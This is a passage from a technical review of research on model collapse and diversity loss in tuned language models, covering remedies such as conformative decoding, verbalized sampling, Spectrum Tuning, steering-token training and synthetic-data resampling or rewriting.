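The analysis also covers a dataset that grows just as fast but is entirely synthetic. Round i then adds 1/i to the error, which grows slowly without limit. The next table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Round | Replace old data | Larger sets, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
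| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pretrained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Test loss rose from round to round when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Using larger all-synthetic sets slowed the rise but did not stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiments do not show whether accumulating data preserves the full variety of human writing.

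For pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it. The models kept major differences such as gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that disputes about model collapse come partly from loose language. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group disagreed because it had stopped rising. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes judging collapse from a single chain of training runs rather than an average over many, since developers of large models can rarely afford to repeat a run.

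Schaeffer and colleagues consider the worst predictions unrealistic because developers don't delete all their data after training a model, but they still regard the disappearance of rare cases as a real threat. Average loss is a poor measure of that threat, because doubling a model's loss on the rarest 1% of texts raises its average loss by only about 1% if those texts started with a typical loss. This may be why Guo and colleagues found that fresh human stories did little for diversity, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that real data kept the test loss stable. The studies also differed in that Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the original data, whereas Guo and colleagues added a small fresh sample.

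Real data can also help indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model generating that data learns from stable sources. It collapses if any of its data comes, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source.

### Narrowing before any reuse

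Instruction tuning can narrow the range of text a model generates before anyone trains on its output. This happened with Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models, which learned from human summaries and judgements. Model collapse can occur without instruction tuning, because a finite sample of any model's output can miss rare texts.

Larger datasets reduce sampling losses but don't correct a tuned generator's bias. A million texts from such a generator will reproduce its skewed proportions very accurately, and a student model that learns them perfectly will be as narrow as the generator after a single round.

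The two processes overlap because developers often tune models on text that other models generated. For example, the supervised fine-tuning that narrowed Olmo 3's Think lineage was also one round of training on synthetic data.

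## Can diversity and conformity be restored?

If a tuned model never seems to write a mixed film review, it may still give such reviews a small probability, and a different way of sampling or prompting could bring them back. Or tuning may have suppressed them so thoroughly that only new training, or text from outside the model, can supply them. Trying a remedy therefore also tests whether the model still has the missing variety. The test is clearest when the remedy adds no information, because a model that writes mixed reviews after training on a thousand of them may simply have learned them again.

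### Why a higher temperature does little

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to try, but its effect depends on how many plausible next tokens the model has left. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\,|\,x)\Big)$$

Here x is the prompt, N is the length of the text, and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts. The branching factor is the effective number of next tokens at an average step. The researchers drew 50 texts per prompt from Llama models on tasks such as exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of the tuned versions. The gap was widest over the first few tokens, where the factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its tuned version.

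A made-up example shows what temperature can do when the branching factor is 1.2. The best next token has a probability of 95.5%, and one good alternative has nearly all of the remaining probability. Another 100,000 tokens would make no sense here and have a probability of one in a billion each.

| Temperature | Best token | Good alternative | All implausible tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.01% |
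| 1.5 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 2 | 22% | 5% | 73% |

At temperature 1.5, the good alternative's share more than doubles, but about one token in 12 is nonsense. At temperature 2, most tokens are nonsense. Nucleus sampling would remove the nonsense. However, with the common threshold of 0.9 at temperature 1, it would also remove the good alternative, because the best token's probability is enough to reach the threshold.

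Experiments support this. When West and Potts raised the temperature in their random number task, the tuned models' outputs were still less uniform than the base model's. Yun and colleagues also found that the collapse in diversity persists at high temperatures.

Yang and colleagues' own test of sampling settings is less direct, because it measured accuracy on science and mathematics questions, not diversity. Moving from temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling to temperature 1 without it reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. They say the drop for tuned models is typically under 10%, but the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model lost a fifth of its accuracy (63.0% to 50.5%). At the lower temperature, the two 70-billion-parameter models had almost the same branching factor on these questions, 1.31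 and 1.28, so something other than branching factor may explain much of the base model's greater sensitivity.

Tuned models may still have alternatives available even though changing the temperature fails to recover them. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped in both base and tuned models, then fell again as the model added more of its own text, so the narrowness depends partly on the context. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a prompting method called String Seed of Thought, which also uses randomness, injecting random strings into the process as a source of variety.

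Yang and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter base model write answers, but let a small tuned model supply a single word wherever the base model was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon afterwards. The researchers infer that tuning mainly uses stock openings such as "Sure" to steer a model toward a narrow range of text that the base model could already produce. Some of the drop may come from the design, since the small model chose words exactly where the base model was uncertain. Like Lake and colleagues' prompting experiment, this one can't show whether a tuned model retains the base model's breadth.

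### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

If a tuned model ranks good alternatives too low, its own base model might correct the ranking. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their version of this idea conformative decoding. At each step of a text:

1. The tuned model computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes the least likely tokens.
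3. The base model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens.
4. The program combines the two and draws a token from the result.

For every token that survives the second step, the combined score is

$$\gamma \log p_{tuned}(y) + (1-\gamma)\log p_{base}(y)$$

The researchers set γ to 0.5, which weights both models equally. They write that a higher γ would increase diversity, but in this formula a higher γ favours the tuned model, so it should reduce diversity.

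In the next example, the base model assigns three good continuations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the tuned model assigns them 90%, 7% and 3%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Tuned model | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Tuned model with nucleus sampling | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Conformative decoding | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Same mixture without nucleus sampling | 75% | 16% | 9% |

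The base model more than doubles the share of B but can't bring back C because the nucleus step has already discarded it. Peeperkorn and colleagues found in early trials that mixing before that step increased variety but often produced poor text.

They tested the method on stories, using 53 story ideas from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Each idea had at least 50 human stories written before language models were in wide use. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then wrote 50 stories for each idea. Because base models often failed to produce a story, every attempt began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. This adds a little variety to every set, but it lets base and tuned models work from nearly the same prompt.

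Before applying the remedy, the researchers compared five tuned models with their base models. All five tuned models wrote less varied stories, in both wording and content. Precision was higher and recall lower, as in Le Bronnec and colleagues' tests. The researchers also tested two generations of OLMo after each stage of tuning. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, but recall and MAUVE fell much more steeply at DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

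Conformative decoding made the stories for a single idea more varied in four of the five models. Llama 3.1, which had lost the least diversity to begin with, became slightly less varied in its wording. Across all the ideas together, recall and MAUVE rose for every model, and precision held steady or improved. The method restored some diversity and conformity without visibly reducing quality, though Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest. The study didn't check whether the stories still followed the prompts.

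Every token in these stories came from the tuned model's own top 95%, so that model could already have produced the added variety. The base model only weighted the tokens better. This is fair evidence that tuning hides some of the variety it appears to remove. The method requires running two models at once. It also requires access to the base model and to both sets of probabilities, which rules out many commercial systems.

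### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, attributes much of the collapse to typicality bias and proposes prompting the model for a distribution instead of a single answer. This requires no access to the model's probabilities. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where one joke has a stated probability of 0.35 and another 0.25. A program then draws one joke from the list according to these numbers.

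The idea is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five is a list with some variety. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct prompt, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. On questions with many correct answers, the models gave more of them with similar precision. The frequencies of their answers also came closer to those in pretraining data, so conformity improved along with diversity. Because the prompt contains no new examples, the extra answers must have been in the tuned model already.

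The stated probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers it could give. The table shows each model's coverage of the possible answers to a set of simple questions when it could list up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
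| The same, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Request in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| The same, with probabilities (the original method) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The original method did worse than the plain request with both models. Asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the position of the instruction made a larger difference on average. These questions have answers that one can list, so the result may not apply to stories. It does fit the BARE experiments, where GPT-4o closed most of its diversity gap with the Llama base model by writing several items in one response.

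Probabilities could still help with conformity. A list of three kinds of film review without probabilities gives each kind equal weight, as generator B did. If the model can also supply each kind's share of real reviews, such as 60% for mixed ones, a program can draw them at those rates. The program then makes the random choice, which tuned models do badly. The proportions in the resulting set will only be as accurate as the model's numbers.

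### Proportions and personas in the prompt

A user who already knows the right proportions might put them in the prompt. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tried this with four tuned Qwen and Llama models. They asked each model about people in various occupations, about 100 times per occupation, and compared the shares of men and women with a target, either labour statistics or an even split. For race and sentiment, the target was an even split. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the target and observed shares.

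Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error for all four models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 0.267 to 0.311. A vaguer instruction to follow real-world statistics generally failed too, probably because the model answers each request separately. If the prompt asks for 90% men, the best single answer is a man, and a model with no record of its other answers cannot use them to determine when the next one should be a woman.

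Personas avoid this problem by giving each request a different speaker. They had mixed results in the BARE experiments and did little for simulated populations. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides a stricter test, because it compares each persona with real people of the same description. Its prompts specified a group by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education, then asked a question from one of three large opinion surveys. The study's measure is the collision ratio:

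$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

The numerator is the chance that two answers from the model agree, and the denominator is the chance that two real members of the group agree. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as diverse as the group's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the group.

Three of the four tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey, so their simulated groups had about a third to two-thirds of the diversity of real ones. A persona can make simulated groups differ from each other, but it can also lead the model to give one stereotyped answer for everyone in a group. Adding more detail to the persona wouldn't necessarily help, because people who match on many characteristics still disagree.

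### Fine-tuning on human answers

The same study then trained the four models on real survey responses with the ordinary SFT loss. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, the only model that had started near the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered.

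Training also reduced diversity where it exceeded the human level. On programming problems, the study compared the structure of models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. Before training, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human solutions, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. SFT on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level.

The theory behind this is short. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and C is the chance of a match, then

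$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{KL(p\,|\,q)}$$

Lowering the SFT loss on unlimited human data lowers this KL divergence, so a model that fits human answers well enough must have roughly the right diversity. But a model can have the right diversity without fitting human answers. If 60% of real film reviews are mixed, 25% positive and 15% negative, a model that writes 60% negative, 25% mixed and 15% positive reviews has a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio only compares the model's diversity with human diversity, so conformity needs a separate check.

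These results confirm that the SFT loss doesn't force a model to be narrow. They are weaker evidence on whether the variety was already hidden in the model, because the training data supplied variety. The study also couldn't detect a loss of faithfulness, because the surveys had fixed answer options and any probability the models gave to other text was ignored.

### Spectrum Tuning

Collecting 3,000 human responses for every new task would be expensive. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, instead train a model on so many varied distributions that it learns to match new ones from a description or a few examples. They want a model to have three properties:

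- In-context steerability is the ability to change its output distribution in response to new information in the prompt, such as examples of one person's emails.
- Valid output coverage is the ability to produce as many of the acceptable answers as possible, which combines diversity with faithfulness.
- Distributional alignment is a match with target frequencies, or conformity.

They tested how ordinary tuning affects steerability by comparing the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a description and several examples, such as one person's previous survey answers, and the model had to predict the next one. In 76 comparisons on tasks with a limited set of answers, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, which is close to what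 these models are trained to do. On tasks with free text, the tuned model predicted the human text less well in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in two.

Examples in the prompt did not cause the problem by themselves. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability that also used examples, tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The tuned models could still use examples to identify the task, but they were worse at using them to revise a strong expectation about the answer.

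#### Data and objective

The training data come from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks contain opinions and preferences that vary from person to person. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as poems in one format, or of random draws from a known distribution. Sorensen and colleagues reserve some sources for testing.

Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by a shuffled series of outputs from the same source. Each output has its own input if it needs one, such as a survey question. The model trains for a single pass through the data with the usual next-token loss, computed only on the output tokens and the marker that ends each output.

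When the model predicts the first output, it can use only the description. Hundreds of different outputs could follow, so it can keep its average loss low only by spreading its probability over them in roughly the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, so it learns to adjust its predictions to them. In a fifth of the training examples, the researchers leave out the description and the loss on the first output, so the model has to infer the task from the outputs alone.

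This design avoids two causes of narrowing in ordinary SFT. Each description comes with many different outputs instead of one demonstration, and those outputs don't repeat in later epochs.

#### Results

The researchers measured coverage on 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing a prime number or the make and model of a car. Each model gave 100 answers, and its yield was the number of different valid ones. The researchers measured conformity on seven datasets with known target frequencies, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target distribution and the model's. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from an equal mixture of both. The table shows averages over the three model families.

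| Model | Yield: description only | Yield: three examples | Yield: both | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Ordinary tuning | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning of the base model | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning of the tuned model | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

When given only a description, the base models rarely gave a valid answer, and the ordinary tuned models kept repeating the same answers. Only about 5% of the valid answers from Gemma and Qwen were distinct. Spectrum-tuned models gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct.

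In Sorensen and colleagues' figures, ordinary tuning increased the divergence from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons, although they report an increase on every dataset. The exception was a task about drawing balls from an urn, where the tuned Llama model was closer to the target (0.086) than its base model (0.124). Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in ten of the 21 comparisons, about equally well in ten and worse in one. It also raised the total probability of valid answers from about 50% in the base models to over 90%.

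The last row of the table is the best available test of whether tuning hides variety or removes it. Training that started from the tuned models reached nearly the same yields, and exactly the same average divergence, as training that started from the base models. The test tasks came from sources outside the training data, so the models can't have learned these distributions from Spectrum Suite. Much of the information about them must have survived ordinary tuning in the weights, even though it no longer showed in the models' output.

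#### What it costs

Spectrum-tuned models are poor assistants. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, they scored 41% (Gemma), 71% (Qwen) and 38% (Llama), while the ordinary tuned versions scored 81%, 87% and 79%. On AlpacaEval, a comparison of chat responses, the spectrum-tuned Gemma model scored 6 and the ordinary tuned version scored 54. The spectrum-tuned models' scores are close to those of the base models, so Spectrum Tuning gains variety partly by not teaching the instruction following that ordinary tuning teaches.

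The same weakness appeared when people judged four responses from Gemma models to each of 200 open-ended prompts. On one set of 100, Spectrum Tuning gave more distinct valid responses than either the base model or the ordinary tuned model. On the other set, it did no better than the base model. The researchers note that many prompts in the second set had precise requirements that their model often failed to meet, such as answering in five words.

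Sorensen and colleagues think good chat and good coverage may fundamentally conflict, in which case a developer would need separate models for the two. They tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they can't say whether larger models could combine the two more easily.

### Training towards a stated target

A developer who cares about one attribute, such as the balance of men and women in generated profiles, can train the model on that attribute directly. Jiang and colleagues add a special steering token for each value, one for "male" and one for "female". The model first draws a steering token and then writes its response. Two losses train these steps together:

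$$L = KL\big(P^*\,|\,P_\theta\big) + L_{KTO}$$

The KL term pushes the probabilities of the steering tokens, P<sub>θ</sub>, towards the target shares, P\*. The other term trains the model to write text that matches the steering token. It comes from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that scores each response as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing responses in pairs.

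The table shows the average error over six targets, for the same models as in the prompting experiment.

| Model | Before training | Target in the prompt | SFT | DPO | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.102 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.324 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.319 | 0.142 | 0.307 | 0.103 |

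Ordinary SFT on examples in the right proportions accounts for 73% to 87% of the improvement. The steering tokens add the rest and are more reliable. Even though SFT lowered one model's errors on average, it made the model less accurate about the share of US software developers who are women. The true share is 21%, and the model assigned them 8% before training and 2% after SFT.

When the target was an even split between men and women, DPO's error was 0.5 for all four models, which means that each model gave only one gender for each occupation. This collapse more likely comes from the course of training, as in the experiment where a model with equal rewards for 1 and 2 settled on one of them. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute it to DPO's tendency to favour a single best response, but half the training pairs prefer a man and half prefer a woman, so the optimum of the DPO loss should leave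 the model's original odds unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues' method improves conformity on the chosen attribute but does not control the rest of the text. A thousand profiles with the right share of women could still describe the same few personalities. The method barely changed the models' general ability. For example, the larger Qwen model's score on IFEval fell from 67.6% to 65.2%.

The method worked less well on longer texts. When the models wrote stories about a day in the life of someone with a given occupation, the method controlled sentiment better than the alternatives but controlled gender no better than an untrained model. For the larger Qwen model with an even gender target, the error was 0.34 both before and after training. Calibrating the token at the start evidently isn't enough if the rest of the story returns to the usual stereotype.

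Two other methods also separate choosing a kind of answer from writing it. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model to respond differently to different mode tokens. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of correct answer when a user asks for them. It reports that the model's attempts then stay varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, while models that start from standard SFT collapse.

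### Resampling a finished dataset

People can also correct a synthetic dataset after the model has written it. Suppose generator B wrote equal numbers of mixed, positive and negative reviews. Sampling them with weights of 1.8, 0.75 and 0.45 restores the real shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. Reweighting can't repair generator A's set, because it contains no mixed reviews.

A useful method therefore has to widen the range of texts before it adjusts their frequencies. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents SynAlign, a system that does both.

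SynAlign first chooses which real texts to show the generator as examples. It uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to give every real text an uncertainty score. It picks the text with the highest score and its nearest neighbours, sets their scores to zero, and lowers the scores of similar texts. It repeats this until no text has a high score. This reaches unusual texts sooner than random selection does.

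The generator first summarises the examples' attributes, which for product reviews might be the product, the customer's experience and the writing style. It then writes new texts from the summary instead of imitating the examples directly.

The last step finds the weights w for resampling. With e for the embeddings of N real texts and e′ for those of M generated ones, it minimises

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta\cdot e_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,\theta\cdot e'_j\Big\|^2$$

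averaged over many random projections θ. Ren and colleagues describe this as minimising the maximum mean discrepancy. But because the projections are linear, the formula compares only the average embeddings of the two sets, so it can't detect a lack of variety around the right average.

The researchers tested SynAlign on film reviews (SST-2), news (AGNews) and Amazon product reviews. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between generated and real texts, where lower is better, and the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on real and generated texts together.

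| Generated data | SST-2: distance | SST-2: accuracy | AGNews: distance | AGNews: accuracy | Amazon: distance | Amazon: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real data only) | – | 92.5% | – | 92.9% | – | 82.0% |
| Simple prompt | 0.192 | 92.6% | 0.047 | 94.0% | 0.093 | 82.7% |
| SynAlign, random selection | 0.008 | 92.9% | 0.065 | 94.3% | 0.121 | 82.0% |
| SynAlign, resampled | 0.008 | 93.3% | 0.052 | 94.8% | 0.107 | 83.8% |

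Resampling brought the SynAlign texts 6% to 20% closer to the real ones and improved the classifier each time. In Ren and colleagues' figures, the full method gave the best match with real data only for SST-2. For news and product reviews, texts from a simple prompt were closer to the real ones, so the figures don't support their conclusion that the full method consistently gives the best match.

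The simple prompt nevertheless produced worse classifiers on all three datasets. Its texts had a smaller vocabulary. The difference was clearest on SST-2, where they contained about 1,000 different words, compared with 7,400 for SynAlign and 13,000 for the real reviews. Greater variety may have helped the classifiers more than a closer match did, though SynAlign's texts may also have been better in other ways. All the gains over real data alone are small, at most about two percentage points.

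SynAlign doesn't change the generator's weights, and it uses the real texts to determine what to vary. It shows that a tuned model can still write many kinds of text when a prompt specifies them closely. The study didn't check whether each text matched its label, so any loss of faithfulness is unknown.

### Rewriting real documents faithfully

A synthetic dataset can take its variety even more directly from real documents if a model rewrites each one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a system for developers who are running out of web text for pretraining. Its generator, a tuned OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, either rephrases a web page or reformats it, for example as a question and answer.

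Reinforcement learning trains the generator with three rewards: one for well-written text, one for text that the model being pretrained has not yet learned, and one for faithfulness to the source page. A rephrased page gets the faithfulness reward only if its meaning is close enough to the original's by an automatic measure, its structure matches, and it is no more than 25% longer. For reformatted pages, a small model judges whether the source supports the content.

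Yu and Xiong checked 1,000 pages that the generator had not trained on and found that the faithfulness reward made a large difference to individual texts.

| Generator | Similarity of rephrased pages to source | Reformatted pages judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| Trained with all three rewards | 0.75 | 96.1% |

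Without the faithfulness reward, training with the rewards for quality and usefulness moved the rephrased pages further from their human-written sources than they had been at the start.

Yu and Xiong then compared whole sets of pages. They divided the embeddings of 500 pages into eight clusters and checked whether each rephrased page stayed in its source's cluster. With the fully trained generator, 99.2% did, compared with 42.2% before training. The trained generator's pages also had nearly the same spread of predictable and surprising text as the originals, whereas the untrained generator's pages were concentrated at the predictable end.

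The rewritten pages also helped in training. The researchers pretrained a 400-million-parameter model from 0.8 billion tokens of real text. Repeating that text gave an average accuracy of 46.8% on nine tests. Adding SynPro's rewritten pages raised this to 50.3%, close to the 51.2% from fresh real text. Without the faithfulness reward, accuracy was 48.5%.

#### Is the trade-off necessary?

SynPro improved faithfulness and conformity at the same time, so the two don't have to conflict. The reason lies in what each text has to be faithful to. One way to make the generated texts match the real ones is to move each rewritten page back to its own source. The Wasserstein distance W is the cost of the cheapest way, so

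$$W \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i, \tilde{x}_i)$$

where d is the distance between a source x<sub>i</sub> and its rewritten version. If every rewritten page stays close to its source, the set can't be far from the set of sources. Faithfulness of single texts then guarantees conformity.

A prompt such as "Write a film review" provides no such guarantee. Generator A's reviews were all faithful to it, and all were positive. When a prompt specifies less about the text, the model's own tendencies determine more of it, and tuning narrows those tendencies. Much of the apparent conflict between faithfulness and conformity may therefore come from vague prompts combined with rewards for general quality.

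The evidence for SynPro's conformity has gaps. Eight clusters separate only broad topics, so a rewritten page could stay in the same cluster even if its tone changed. The comparison of whole sets also leaves out the generator trained without the faithfulness reward, so it doesn't isolate that reward's effect on the distribution, although the results for single pages point the same way. Yu and Xiong acknowledge that the rewritten pages remain somewhat more predictable than the originals and suggest that model-generated text may always involve some narrowing.

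SynPro also doesn't show that the generator has recovered any variety of its own, because the variety comes from the source pages. If a developer had a model faithfully rewrite ten real film reviews a thousand times each, the 10,000 results would cover only the opinions in the original ten.
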